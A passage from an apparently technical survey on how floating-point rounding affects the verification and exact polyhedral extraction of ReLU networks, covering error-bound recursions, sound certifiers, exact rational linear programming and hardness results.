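Let eₖ be the list of error limits for the outputs of layer k, with one entry per neuron, and let |W| be the matrix W with every entry replaced by its absolute value. The inputs to layer k may already be wrong by eₖ₋₁, which contributes at most |Wₖ|eₖ₋₁ to the errors of the pre-activations. The layer then adds rounding errors of its own. ReLU does not round, and it never increases the distance between two numbers. It follows that the errors stay within

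eₖ = |Wₖ|eₖ₋₁ + γₙ₊₁(|Wₖ|(|zₖ₋₁| + eₖ₋₁) + |bₖ|),

where zₖ₋₁ is the exact output of the previous layer and n is its width. The recursion starts from e₀ = 0, because the program reads its inputs exactly as they are stored. To cover a whole set of inputs, one replaces |zₖ₋₁| with its largest possible value over the set.

As an example, take a controller with two inputs between −1 and 1 and two hidden layers:

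- h₁ = ReLU(1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 0.25)
- h₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + 2x₂ − 0.5)
- g₁ = ReLU(2h₁ − h₂ + 0.5)
- g₂ = ReLU(−h₁ + 1.5h₂ + 1)
- y = g₁ − g₂

Binary32 can store all these weights exactly. Each hidden neuron has two inputs, so γ₃ ≈ 3u applies. The table omits terms in u², which are too small to affect the figures.

| Value | Largest size | Error from the previous layer | New rounding error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
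| h₁ | 2.25 | 0 | 3u × 2.25 | 6.75u |
| h₂ | 2.5 | 0 | 3u × 3.5 | 10.5u |
| g₁ | 5 | 2 × 6.75u + 10.5u = 24u | 3u × 7.5 | 46.5u |
| g₂ | 4.75 | 6.75u + 1.5 × 10.5u = 22.5u | 3u × 7 | 43.5u |
| y | 5 | 46.5u + 43.5u = 90u | 5u | 95u |

The bound of 95u is about 5.7 × 10⁻⁶ in binary32. If a proof shows that the real-number network keeps y below a limit by more than this, the binary32 program also stays below the limit, whatever the order of its additions. The bound is about 10⁻¹⁴ in binary64 and about 0.05 in binary16, which has 11 significant binary digits. A controller may not have a margin as large as 0.05. The actual errors are smaller, partly because multiplying by 2 or 0.5 needs no rounding.

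Murray tracks one number per layer instead of one per neuron, an upper bound Dₖ on the length of the layer's error vector. The bound follows the recursion Dₖ = αₖDₖ₋₁ + βₖ, where αₖ is slightly larger than the spectral norm of the weight matrix (the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a vector) and βₖ is the layer's own rounding error. In wide layers this bound can be tighter, because the spectral norm reflects cancellation between positive and negative weights, which is lost in |Wₖ|. Before each step, Murray's method also checks that no value in the layer can overflow.

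### Differences in the middle of a region

Because folding changes the order of operations, the extracted map and the program round at different points, and their results can differ far from any boundary. Take f(x) = w·ReLU(wx) with w = 1 + 2⁻¹². For x > 0, the folded weight is w² = 1 + 2⁻¹¹ + 2⁻²⁴. This needs 25 binary digits, one more than binary32 has, and a tool that folds in binary32 stores 1 + 2⁻¹¹. At x = 3 the three functions give:

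| Function | Output at x = 3 |
|---|---|
| Real-number network | 3 + 3·2⁻¹¹ + 3·2⁻²⁴ |
| Extracted map, folded in binary32 | 3 + 3·2⁻¹¹ |
| Running network in binary32 | 3 + 3·2⁻¹¹ + 4·2⁻²⁴ |

The program computes 3w without error. Its second multiplication should give 3w², the value in the first row, but this lies three quarters of the way from one binary32 number to the next, so the program rounds it up. The extracted map's result is too low by 3·2⁻²⁴, and the program's is too high by 2⁻²⁴. Storing w² exactly in the extracted map would remove only the map's error.

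In a larger network, each folded weight is a dot product with one term per active neuron, so the dot-product bound applies to folding too. Folding in binary64 instead of binary32 makes the rounding errors from folding about 500 million times smaller, but it does not reduce the execution error of a network that runs in binary32.

Beuzeville, Buttari and colleagues (2025) prove in *Deterministic and probabilistic rounding error analysis of neural networks in floating-point arithmetic* that, at any given input, the program's output is exactly what a real-number network with slightly different weights would produce. In a ReLU network, each weight changes by at most a fraction γₙ of its size, where n is the number of inputs to its layer. Because these changes depend on the input, the program matches a different nearby network at each input, rather than a single ReLU network with slightly displaced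 regions. Over one region, its graph is jagged, while the extracted map's graph is flat.

In an early experiment, reported in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) took an image and changed only the pixel to which the network's output was most sensitive, by at most 10⁻⁶. No neuron switched on or off, so in real arithmetic the output would have changed in proportion to the change in the pixel. Instead, the measured output jumped up and down irregularly.

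They also compared five implementations of convolution layers in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, two for ordinary processors and three for graphics cards. They ran the first layer of one network on every test image in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. That layer only multiplies and adds, yet the implementations usually had different errors. One of them used the Winograd algorithm, which adds inputs together first to reduce the number of multiplications and is known for larger errors than the others. Because Winograd computes different products, rather than just adding the usual ones in another order, the dot-product bound above does not cover it and it needs a separate analysis.

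### Another activation pattern near a boundary

If the error of a neuron's pre-activation is at most e, the program can get the neuron's state wrong only where the true pre-activation lies between −e and e. These points form a strip that extends e/‖a‖ to each side of the neuron's hyperplane, where a is the vector of folded weights. In the example controller, the pre-activation of g₁ is 4x₁ − x₂ + 1.5 wherever h₁ and h₂ are both on. With an error limit of 46.5u, the strip extends about 6.7 × 10⁻⁷ to each side of the line. Smaller folded weights make the strip wider. If the weights cancel completely and the constant is also zero, the strip fills the whole region, and rounding may turn the neuron on anywhere in that region.

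Within these strips, the program can produce an activation pattern that is missing from the extracted list. Suppose two neurons have pre-activations 3x − 1 and 1 − 3x. In the real-number network, both are off only at x = 1/3, which is not a binary32 number, so no binary32 input produces this pattern. But at the binary32 number just above 1/3, about 0.33333334, the program rounds 3x to 1 and both neurons are off. If the extraction tool has discarded the both-off region, a runtime monitor that uses the program's pattern to look up the formula will find no entry. It is safer for the monitor to look up the formula by finding the polyhedron that contains the input.

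The limit on the error in a continuous output holds even when the activation pattern is wrong, because the recursion never uses the pattern. For example, if a neuron's pre-activation should be 2 × 10⁻⁷ and the program computes −10⁻⁷, the neuron outputs 0 instead of 2 × 10⁻⁷. The output error is then 2 × 10⁻⁷, which is smaller than the pre-activation error of 3 × 10⁻⁷. The example controller's output y stays within 5.7 × 10⁻⁶ of its real-number value on both sides of every boundary and on the boundary itself.

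There is no such limit for a controller that picks the action with the highest score. Suppose g₁ is the score for steering left and g₂ the score for steering right. The difference between the scores has an error of at most 90u, or 5.4 × 10⁻⁶. The program picks the same action as the real-number network if the true scores differ by more than that, but it may pick the other action in the region where they are closer. The error is then the whole difference between left and right. Switching to binary64 makes this region about 500 million times narrower but doesn't change the size of the error inside it. A sound proof has to allow both actions throughout the region, as it does at exact ties.

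Murray gives a smaller limit for the error in the difference between two scores. The two output neurons read the same hidden values, so an error in those values affects both scores and partly cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The limit therefore multiplies the error in the hidden values by the difference between the two neurons' rows of weights. Rounding errors in the output layer may not cancel, because the program computes each score separately.

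Jia and Rinard prove that a continuous classifier always has inputs at which it is robust by a margin smaller than the rounding error. For each input x, consider the smallest lead that the correct class has over the others among all inputs within a distance ε of x. This lead changes continuously with x. It is positive at an input the network classifies robustly and negative at one it misclassifies, so somewhere in between it is positive but smaller than any given rounding error. A verifier using exact arithmetic would declare the network robust at that point. Jia and Rinard found such points by darkening an image until the verifier MIPVerify could only just prove it robust. They then found images within the permitted distance that the actual implementations classified differently.

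Murray collected pairs of inputs that an exact-arithmetic certifier had wrongly guaranteed to share a class, 30 for each of three image classifiers in each number format. These counterexamples show how the width of the zone depends on the format.

| Format | Distance between the two inputs |
|---|---|
| binary16 | 4 × 10⁻⁴ to 9 × 10⁻³ |
| binary32 | 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| binary64 | 10⁻¹⁶ to 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

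These distances are far too small to matter for images. Murray found no counterexample in binary32 when he searched around ordinary test images at the distances researchers normally certify. But that result depends on the networks. In variants that compute almost the same function with much larger intermediate values, he found counterexamples for 24 certified test images on MNIST, 204 on Fashion MNIST (pictures of clothing) and 370 on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). The certifier's results barely changed, because its check does not depend on the size of the intermediate values.

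### Theoretical and practical soundness

Many verifiers use interval arithmetic, which tracks a lower and an upper limit for every value. They round lower limits down and upper limits up, so the interval always contains the real-number result and the verifier is theoretically sound. The verifier is practically sound only if the interval also contains the running network's result.

Szász and colleagues show that interval limits hold for the running network if the verifier performs the same operations as the program, in the same order and at the same precision. Suppose two numbers in the program lie inside the verifier's intervals for them. Their exact sum then lies between the sum of the lower limits and the sum of the upper limits. The verifier rounds the lower sum down and the upper sum up, so the program's rounded sum still lies between them. The same argument works for multiplication and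 ReLU, so it extends one operation at a time through the whole network.

If the order differs, the argument fails. Szász (2026), in *On the Challenges of Sound Verification of Neural Networks*, gives the example of adding 2⁵³, 1 and 1 in binary64:

| Order | Program's result | Verifier's interval |
|---|---|---|
| (2⁵³ + 1) + 1 | 2⁵³ | from 2⁵³ to 2⁵³ + 4 |
| (1 + 1) + 2⁵³ | 2⁵³ + 2 | exactly 2⁵³ + 2 |

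Both intervals contain the true sum, 2⁵³ + 2. But if the program adds in the first order and the verifier in the second, the program's result lies outside the verifier's interval. A difference in precision causes the same problem. A verifier working in binary64 computes 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ as exactly 1, but a binary32 program adding from left to right gets 0.

When the order of operations is unknown or changes between runs, a practically sound interval must contain the result of every possible order. Szász and colleagues argue that this is computationally much harder than theoretical soundness. Even ten numbers can be added two at a time in 34,459,425 ways, counting a + b and b + a as the same. None of the verifiers they tested covered every deployment environment.

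The dot-product bound holds even when the order of summation is unknown, unlike intervals that follow a single order. For the three numbers in the table, the bound allows an error of slightly more than 2, which covers both results. A verifier can therefore compute an interval for each pre-activation in any convenient order and then widen it by γₙ₊₁ times the sum of the absolute values of the terms. The widening takes about as much work as computing the interval. The final interval is wider because the bound allows for the worst rounding at every step, which may be far more error than any actual order produces.

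Szász reports two newer verifiers, FPSoundIBP and FPSoundSymbolic, that handle an unknown order of addition. In February 2026 the work was still being prepared for publication, and Szász gave no figures for their speed or precision. According to the presentation, only these two can cover the networks that had misled other verifiers. Murray's error limit also holds for any order of addition, so there is more than one way to handle an unknown order.

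### Certification with a rounding allowance

Murray's certifier uses a Lipschitz constant L, a limit on how fast the lead of the top class can change as the input moves. In real arithmetic, the class cannot change within a distance ε of an input if the lead at that input is greater than Lε. The running network has no Lipschitz constant, because rounding can make its outputs differ by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. Murray therefore keeps the constant of the real-number network and subtracts two rounding allowances from the lead. The first covers the difference between the running network's output and the real-number output at the given input, and the second covers that difference at any other input within ε.

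The allowances hold for any order of addition, although Murray's machine-checked proof covers only left-to-right addition. They assume rounding to nearest, and a separate check rules out overflow. The theory does not cover fused layers or special low-precision hardware.

Murray tested the method on binary32 classifiers of images, handwritten characters (EMNIST) and particle-physics data (HIGGS). The table gives the percentage of test inputs that each version could certify.

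| Network | Real arithmetic | Worst-case allowance | Allowance reduced by measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.74 | 95.50 | 95.65 |
| Fashion MNIST | 83.65 | 82.16 | 82.98 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 86.17 | 85.01 | 85.66 |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 77.75 | 74.06 | 76.24 |
| HIGGS | 82.88 | 76.76 | 81.62 |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.12 | 18.90 | 32.95 |

The last column uses a second run of the network in binary64. The difference between the two runs, plus the small worst-case error of the binary64 run, is a proven bound on the binary32 error at that input. The second run also gives the actual sizes of the intermediate values, which reduces the error allowance for nearby inputs.

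The CIFAR-10 network loses many certificates. Its size does not explain this, because the 62-class EMNIST network has the same hidden layers and loses few. Rounding errors grow with the length of the input vector, and Murray compares that length with the distance to be certified. The ratio is 207 for CIFAR-10 and 35 for the EMNIST network. Controllers with few inputs and a reasonable safety margin should be closer to the EMNIST case. The allowance removed no certificates in binary64, but in binary16 the method certified nothing.

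The way a verifier accounts for rounding greatly affects how many inputs it can verify. Murray also ran ERAN, an older verifier that accounts for floating-point execution by adding an allowance to every product inside its analysis. These allowances compound from layer to layer. ERAN's binary32 analysis verified 90% of the MNIST test images but at most 0.02% on each of the other four image networks. Murray's method took 2 to 16 milliseconds per input on a laptop.

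### Limits for single operators

*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2026) uses rounding limits to check whether a remote provider ran the model a customer paid for. Different graphics cards give slightly different results, so the check has to accept small discrepancies. For each operator, such as a matrix multiplication, TAO computes a limit on the rounding error of every output. It assumes that each operation follows the IEEE standard and rounds to nearest, but it lets libraries add in any order, so the same limits apply across devices.

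TAO gives a worst-case factor, γₖ, and a smaller probabilistic one, about 4u√k, which holds for a given sum with a probability of at least 99.93% under its assumptions. For 4,096 additions in binary32, the worst-case factor is about 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ and the probabilistic one about 1.5 × 10⁻⁵. Beuzeville and colleagues extend the same square-root rule to whole networks. The rule assumes that each rounding error has mean zero, whatever the earlier errors were. This is true of stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random. Ordinary rounding is deterministic and can err in the same direction many times in a row, so the probabilistic bound can't be used to prove a claim about every input.

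Yao and colleagues ran transformers, the kind of network behind language models, on four types of graphics card and found errors 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the worst-case limits. The average discrepancy per operator was typically between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ and did not grow steadily with depth.

They also tried to change a model's prediction by adding errors that stayed within the limits at every operator. With worst-case limits, up to 58.6% of attempts on the language model BERT-large succeeded. With limits based on measured errors, none did, even after they tripled those limits. So for large networks, the operators' combined worst-case limits can be too loose to determine the final answer, even though real rounding errors hardly affect it.

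TAO does not combine its error bounds into one for the whole network, a step Yao and colleagues consider impractical for deep models. It also ignores rounding in its own calculation of the bounds. Both choices are reasonable for settling disputes about a computation, but converting a network to polyhedra requires a proven bound on the error in the final output. For small controllers, the layer-by-layer recursion provides one.

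### Rounding inside the solver's constraints

A verifier can also build the rounding error into the optimisation problem. In *Sound Floating-Point Neural Network Verification with MILP*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) replace each floating-point calculation with a real-number interval that contains its result. They then encode the network as a mixed-integer linear program, a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. The whole-number variables usually record which neurons are on.

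In a simple version of this idea, the equation a = w·z + b for a pre-activation becomes two inequalities,

w·z + b − e ≤ a ≤ w·z + b + e,

where e is the limit on the neuron's own rounding error. Near a boundary, the solver may then treat the neuron as on or off, whichever is worse for safety. Whether the encoding covers every order of addition depends on e. The dot-product bound gives a value that does, but a value that comes from following one sequence of operations covers only that sequence.

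Yang and colleagues report that their tool, FMIPVerify, verifies the robustness of floating-point ReLU networks significantly better than MIPVerify. According to Murray, they tested it on networks that took 7 × 7 pixel images as input and were about a tenth the size of his own. The value of e must also cover the solver's feasibility tolerance, unless a separate check confirms the solver's answer.

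### Verifying the program itself

The most direct approach is to verify the network's source code. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) translates networks into C programs and checks them with general-purpose software verifiers. The code fixes the order of every addition, so the verifiers need to consider only that order. The result applies to the deployed controller if the compiler keeps that order and does not introduce fused multiply-adds.

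The eight verifiers solved few of the benchmark's 912 verification problems, and none proved more than 76 programs safe in any configuration. In its best configuration, ESBMC gave 162 correct answers and no wrong ones, and it ran out of time or memory on the other 750. CBMC found many more real faults, but in one configuration it also reported faults in 121 correct programs. PeSCo made the more dangerous mistake of declaring faulty programs safe, doing so for between 10 and 27 programs depending on the configuration.

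This bit-by-bit verification removes the need to estimate execution error, but it is still too slow for most of the benchmark's networks. It may be feasible for a controller as small as the one in the worked example. For much larger networks, it is more practical to verify the extracted map and subtract a rounding allowance from the safety margin.

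## What does exact rational arithmetic guarantee, and what does it cost?

A rounding allowance covers the execution error. An extraction tool can remove the extraction error by computing with exact fractions, because every stored weight is a fraction whose denominator is a power of two. For example, the binary32 number nearest to 0.1 is exactly 13,421,773/2²⁷. Folding uses only sums and products, which preserve this form, so all the folded weights of the real-number network have it too. Finding a corner also requires division, which can produce other denominators. For example, ReLU(3x − 1) switches at 1/3, which is still a ratio of whole numbers, although no binary format can store it exactly.

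If a program stores each number's numerator and denominator as integers of any length, every addition, multiplication and comparison is exact. With a correct algorithm and no bugs, the program returns every region that has volume and no phantom regions, and its formulas match the real-number network at every real input. The time and memory it needs depend mainly on how long the integers become.

### An extraction without rounding

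An exact extraction follows the same steps as a rounded one, with some changes:

1. Read the stored binary value of each weight. A file that lists the weight above as 0.1 describes a different network.
2. Multiply the layers together without rounding.
3. Compare rows by dividing each one by the absolute value of its first nonzero coefficient. The neurons x + 3y and 3x + 9y then have identical rows. Scaling rows to length 1 would not work, because the length of a row such as (1, 1) is √2, which is not a fraction.
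4. Test each candidate pattern by maximising the slack t that every inequality can spare. The inscribed radius is unsuitable because it also involves the lengths of the rows.

The slack test is always feasible, because any point satisfies its inequalities if t is negative enough. A positive maximum of t means that the region has volume, zero means that the closed inequalities have a solution but the region has no volume, and a negative maximum means that they have no solution. An exact solver can tell these cases apart, so it can distinguish the sliver of width 10⁻⁸ from the impossible pattern, which an ordinary solver could not do reliably.

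An algorithm that assumes general position can still fail on degenerate inputs under exact arithmetic. Edge subdivision, for example, needs a rule for handling zeros, such as symbolic perturbation.

### How long the numbers become

Take a binary32 controller with five inputs, two hidden layers of 64 neurons and an output layer. Suppose every nonzero weight and bias is at least 2⁻¹⁰ (about 0.001) and less than 1 in absolute value. Each of these numbers has a significand of 24 binary digits. Their exponents span ten consecutive values, so writing them all over one denominator adds up to nine digits. Every weight and bias is then an integer of at most 33 binary digits divided by 2³³.

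Multiplying two integers adds their lengths, and summing 64 products adds up to six more digits.

| Number | Binary digits above the line | Below the line |
|---|---|---|
| Stored weight | 33 | 2³³ |
| Folded weight, second hidden layer | 2 × 33 + 6 = 72 | 2⁶⁶ |
| Folded weight, output layer | 3 × 33 + 12 = 111 | 2⁹⁹ |
| Coordinate of a vertex | up to 366 | an integer of up to 366 digits |

The last row is for a vertex where five second-layer neurons switch, so its coordinates solve five linear equations. Multiplying the equations by 2⁶⁶ makes their coefficients integers of at most 72 bits. Cramer's rule expresses each coordinate as a ratio of two determinants. By Hadamard's inequality, a determinant is at most the product of its rows' lengths, and a row of five such integers has length at most √5 × 2⁷². The determinant is therefore below 5^2.5 × 2³⁶⁰, so it has at most 366 bits. Gleixner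 and Steffy (2019), in *Linear Programming using Limited-Precision Oracles*, bound the denominators of a linear program's solutions in the same way.

The length of a folded weight grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers, and solving for a vertex multiplies that length by about the number of inputs. Very small weights can matter more than either factor. The last digit of a binary32 weight near 10⁻²⁰ stands for 2⁻⁹⁰, so one such weight in each layer raises the bound for the output from 111 digits to 282. If the weights used the whole range of binary32, the bound would be 843 digits. Setting negligible weights to zero before deployment keeps the numbers shorter.

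*Tropical Expressivity of Neural Networks* (Lezeau, Walker and colleagues, 2024) lists the coefficients of a randomly initialised network with two inputs and six hidden neurons. Their denominators reach 2¹⁰⁶, as one would expect from multiplying two 53-bit binary64 significands.

Worst-case bounds can be far too pessimistic for other linear programs. Gleixner and Steffy give an example with three constraints, six variables and single-digit integer coefficients. A classical theorem guarantees an exact answer only if an approximate solver first gets within about 10⁻¹⁶⁹⁰⁵⁹ of the optimum. But no corner has a denominator above 8, so an error below 1/128 in each coordinate is enough to identify the right fractions. Folded rows, by contrast, have long coefficients and few zeros, so the denominators of their corners probably come much closer to the worst-case bound.

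### Keeping the basis and discarding the coordinates

The obvious way to solve a linear program exactly is to run the simplex method entirely in rational arithmetic. Applegate, Cook and colleagues did this in *Exact solutions to linear programming problems* by replacing every floating-point operation in their solver QSopt with a rational one. Of 170 small problems, 13 ran more than 800 times slower in the rational version, and the rest ran about 108 times slower on average. The worst case took 5,547 seconds instead of 0.2. Running times rose with the length of the numbers in the solution.

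A faster method finds a candidate answer in floating point, then recomputes and checks it exactly. At an optimal corner, enough constraints hold with equality to determine the point, and the list of those constraints is called a basis. A floating-point solver returns a basis and rounded coordinates. The coordinates are approximate, but the basis is a list of row numbers, so it is either right or wrong. An exact solver discards the coordinates and solves the basis equations in fractions. It then checks that the resulting point satisfies all the other constraints and that no feasible point is better. If both checks succeed, the answer is exact, regardless of the floating-point solver's rounding errors.

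A floating-point solver often finds the right basis. Applegate and colleagues cite earlier work in which a solver with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ found truly optimal bases for all but five problems in a standard collection. When the check fails, their exact solver, QSopt_ex, repeats the calculation with longer floating-point numbers, first with 128 bits and then with about 1.5 times as many bits in each round. Ordinary double precision was enough for 51.9% of their benchmark problems, and 256 bits were enough for 98.9%.

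Gleixner, Steffy and Wolter (2015), in *Iterative Refinement for Linear Programming*, stay in double precision and zoom in on the error instead. One of their examples is to minimise x₁ + x₂ subject to

2x₁ + x₂ ≥ 3, x₁ + 2x₂ ≥ 3, x₁ + x₂ ≥ 2 + 10⁻⁶, and x₁, x₂ ≥ 0.

The boundaries of the first three constraints almost meet at (1, 1), as in the earlier example of three lines. A floating-point solver may return (1, 1), which violates the third constraint by only 10⁻⁶. The method calculates this violation exactly, moves (1, 1) to the origin, and enlarges everything a million times. The first three constraints become

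2x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, x₁ + 2x₂ ≥ 0, x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1.

The violation is now 1, which exceeds any solver's tolerance. The solver might return (−1, 2). Dividing this by a million and adding it to (1, 1) gives (1 − 10⁻⁶, 1 + 2 × 10⁻⁶), which satisfies every constraint exactly. The method can repeat this step as often as necessary. The constraint coefficients stay the same throughout, and only the right-hand sides, bounds and objective change.

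Refinement produces increasingly accurate approximations, but the solver needs one more step to get exact fractions. It can solve the basis equations in rational arithmetic or reconstruct each coordinate from its approximation. If a fraction's denominator is at most M, an approximation with an error below 1/(2M²) uniquely determines the fraction, which a version of Euclid's algorithm can find. For the 366-bit denominators in the table, reconstruction could need an error below 10⁻²²⁰. Solving the equations directly is probably better for a network with few inputs.

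Gleixner and Steffy tested both versions in the solver SoPlex on 1,202 linear programs with a two-hour limit. The basis version, which solves the basis equations, solved 1,191 programs, the reconstruction version solved 1,189, and QSopt_ex solved 1,163. On the less trivial problems that all three solved, the basis version was 1.85 times as fast as QSopt_ex. It usually solved the exact equations only once, in less than 0.1 seconds. But for 21 problems, that step took more than 90% of the running time.

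Refinement alone can't recover if the floating-point solver breaks down. Eifler, Nicolas-Thouvenin and Gleixner (2023), in *Combining Precision Boosting with LP Iterative Refinement for Exact Linear Optimization*, therefore raise the precision whenever refinement fails or stops making progress. They tested the combination on problems where the first double-precision basis was wrong. It solved 79 of 84 such problems from a general collection, compared with 44 for refinement alone. It also solved all 91 taken from difficult steps of larger exact calculations, compared with 26 for refinement alone.

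### When the solver reports no solution

Extraction tools discard a pattern when the solver reports that no point satisfies its inequalities, so this answer must also be exact. A proof of infeasibility consists of nonnegative multipliers that combine the inequalities into a contradiction. For the impossible pattern in the sliver example, adding x ≤ 0 to −x ≤ −10⁻⁸ gives 0 ≤ −10⁻⁸. When a floating-point solver reports infeasibility, Gleixner and colleagues solve a second linear program that always has a solution, and its optimum shows whether the report was right. The slack test's linear program also always has a solution, and its optimum shows whether the pattern is feasible.

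Ordinary solvers can be wrong about infeasibility by far more than their tolerances. *Lower Bounds for Minimum-Cardinality Infeasible Subsystems in Mixed-Integer Linear Programs* (2026) describes 118 conditions from a benchmark problem that Gurobi and the open-source solver SCIP both report as infeasible, even when every condition is relaxed by the tolerance. But a point with coordinates as large as 1.1 × 10²⁴ satisfies all 118 exactly. The benchmark problem has 66 variables with no finite bound. Restricting an extraction to a bounded set of inputs would probably avoid an error this extreme.

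### Measured slowdowns

*The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (Hojny, Besançon et al., 2025) introduces an exact mode for mixed-integer linear programs. Such a program can encode an entire ReLU network, as in FMIPVerify, so a verifier can use this mode to check the real-number network without listing its regions. SCIP reads the coefficients as exact fractions and calls SoPlex when it needs to solve a linear program exactly. For most intermediate bounds it uses directed rounding instead, because solving every linear program exactly would take too long.

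| Exact method | Compared with | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Simplex method entirely in fractions | QSopt | about 108 times for most small problems, up to 27,715 |
| QSopt_ex | QSopt | 1.8 to 6.9 times, depending on problem size and algorithm |
| SCIP exact mode | SCIP with the same features | 3 to 4 times |
| SCIP exact mode | SCIP with default settings | about 10 times |

The figures for QSopt_ex exclude very quick problems and six that it could not solve in five days. SCIP's exact mode also solved only 161 problems within its two-hour limit, compared with 342 for the default settings.

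None of these benchmarks resembles polyhedral extraction, which solves many small linear programs with long coefficients. With five inputs, the slack test has six variables, so checking a basis for 300 neurons means solving a system of six equations and doing roughly 1,800 multiplications. This is little work even when the numbers have several hundred digits. An exact search with few inputs should therefore be practical, though it may need more than a million such checks. With hundreds of inputs, the systems become much larger and the numbers in their solutions much longer.

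### Exact extraction of whole networks

Lezeau and colleagues wrote a library for exact extraction that runs on OSCAR, a computer algebra system. It uses tropical geometry, a branch of mathematics in which taking a maximum plays the role of addition, and ordinary addition plays the role of multiplication. Any ReLU network output is a difference of two maxima of affine functions. For the three-interval network, it is

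max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1).

Each maximum divides the input space into polyhedra according to which term is largest. The library intersects the polyhedra of the first maximum with those of the second and discards every intersection with zero volume. It then joins touching pieces that have the same formula, so it counts linear regions instead of activation patterns.

The library's networks also apply ReLU to the output. For each architecture, Lezeau and colleagues averaged the results over 25 networks:

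| Inputs | Hidden layers | Linear regions | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 11.84 | 2.57 |
| 3 | 5 | 20.88 | 4.76 |
| 6 | 2 | 4.0 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 2, 2 | 5.56 | 25.18 |
| 3 | 3, 2 | 14.72 | 38.51 |

These networks are tiny compared with those that floating-point tools such as Hyperlyve can handle. The main reason is probably the number of terms in the two maxima, not the arithmetic. That number grows quickly with depth, so adding a second hidden layer made the library much slower even when there were fewer regions. A search from region to region with an exact solver would not need these maxima.

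The exact counts also show how unreliable sampling can be. For networks with two inputs and six hidden neurons, a sampling method found an average of 14.3 to 18.6 regions, depending on its settings, while the exact average was 11.84. Missing some regions would lower the count, so the likely cause of the overcount is the method's test for whether two points with the same slope belong to one region. The test evaluates the network at the midpoint between them, which can lie outside the region if the region is not convex.

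The library's largest example is a classifier of handwritten digits with 784 inputs and four hidden neurons. It has nine linear regions, and Lezeau and colleagues describe one of them as containing several small bounded polyhedra. That can't be right for the full input space, because the four hidden neurons depend on only four combinations of the inputs. An input can therefore move in at least 780 independent directions without changing the output, and every region extends infinitely along them. The description may refer to a lower-dimensional view, but it shows that results still need checking when the arithmetic is exact. Hojny and colleagues make a similar point about SCIP, whose code is too complex to prove correct. SCIP can instead write out the steps behind its result for a separate program to check.

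### Adding noise does not make verification easy

*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) proves that adding random noise to the parameters does not make exact verification fast for every network. Such noise removes exact coincidences among the weights with high probability, so it might have helped if those coincidences were what made the hardest networks difficult to verify.

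In Soltanalian's model, an adversary chooses a network and a limit for its output. Every weight and bias then receives independent Gaussian noise, and each noisy value is clipped to the range from −2 to 2 and rounded to a multiple of 2⁻ᴮ, where B is the number of bits needed for the longest number in the problem. An exact verifier must decide whether any input in a given box pushes the output above the limit. Soltanalian proves that no such verifier has polynomial expected running time for every choice of network, unless randomised algorithms can quickly solve every problem whose solutions are easy to check. This holds even when the network has one hidden layer with at most three inputs per neuron and the noise has a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹, or about 0.0005.

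The proof turns a logical formula into a network. The formula has m clauses, each satisfied if at least one of three statements is true. A statement has a value s between 0 (false) and 1 (true), and four neurons represent each clause:

- Three compute ReLU(s − 1/2), one for each statement, with output weight 2/3.
- One computes ReLU(s̄ − 1/3), where s̄ is the average of the three values, with output weight −1.

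If k ≥ 1 of a clause's statements are true, the first three neurons contribute k/3 and the fourth subtracts (k − 1)/3, so the clause contributes 1/3. If none is true, the clause contributes 0. Soltanalian also proves that values between 0 and 1 can't produce a higher total, so the network's maximum is one third of the largest number of clauses that can be true together.

Distinguishing satisfiable formulas from those in which at least a tenth of the clauses must fail is already hard. The maximum is m/3 in the first case and at most 0.3m in the second, so an output limit halfway between them leaves a margin of m/60, or about 0.017m, on either side. The expected effect of the noise is at most about 0.009m, and the probability that it changes the correct answer is at most e^(−m/8). A verifier that was fast on the noisy networks would therefore solve the original problem.

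The difficulty comes from the large number of combinations rather than from fragile coincidences. Soltanalian does not claim that trained networks are usually hard to verify. The number of network inputs grows with the size of the formula, so the theorem does not rule out fast verification of controllers with a small, fixed number of inputs.

For a fixed number of inputs and layers, exact enumeration takes polynomial time, but the degree of the polynomial grows with both. Froese and colleagues prove that this simple method is essentially the best possible if the exponential time hypothesis is true. This widely held conjecture implies that deciding whether formulas like those above can be satisfied takes exponential time in the worst case. Exact arithmetic adds only a polynomial factor, because every region has a description of polynomial length. For large networks, the number of regions is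 the greater obstacle.

### Faithful to the stored weights

An exact tool also reproduces slivers that exist only because of how the weights were stored. Suppose two neurons are specified with pre-activations 0.1x + y and 0.3x + 3y. In decimal, the second is three times the first, so both neurons switch on the same line. In binary64, the stored value of 0.3 is 2⁻⁵⁵ less than three times the stored value of 0.1. The two lines therefore have slightly different slopes and cross at the origin, so an exact tool finds four regions instead of two. The extra regions are wedges that extend to infinity but are about 9 × 10⁻¹⁸ wide at |x| = 1.

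As in the three-line example, the exact tool correctly describes the real-number network, even if the designer intended something else. If a tool merges the two lines, the change counts as extraction error. A simpler remedy is to choose weights that binary can store exactly, such as 0.125 and 0.375, before deploying the network.

Even a perfect extraction leaves the execution error unchanged, as Murray's counterexamples showed. For some controllers, though, counting bits can prove that the program never rounds. Suppose the controller with five inputs and two layers of 64 neurons receives inputs that are multiples of 2⁻⁷ between −1 and 1, as an 8-bit sensor might supply. If its weights and biases are also multiples of 2⁻⁷ and less than 1 in absolute value, every intermediate result is a multiple of 2⁻²⁸ and less than 2¹⁷ in absolute value. Such numbers need at most 45 binary digits, and binary64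 has 53. The program therefore makes no rounding errors, whatever the order of addition, and an exact extraction matches the running network at every input the sensor can supply.

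## How can rounded arithmetic still give a guaranteed partition?

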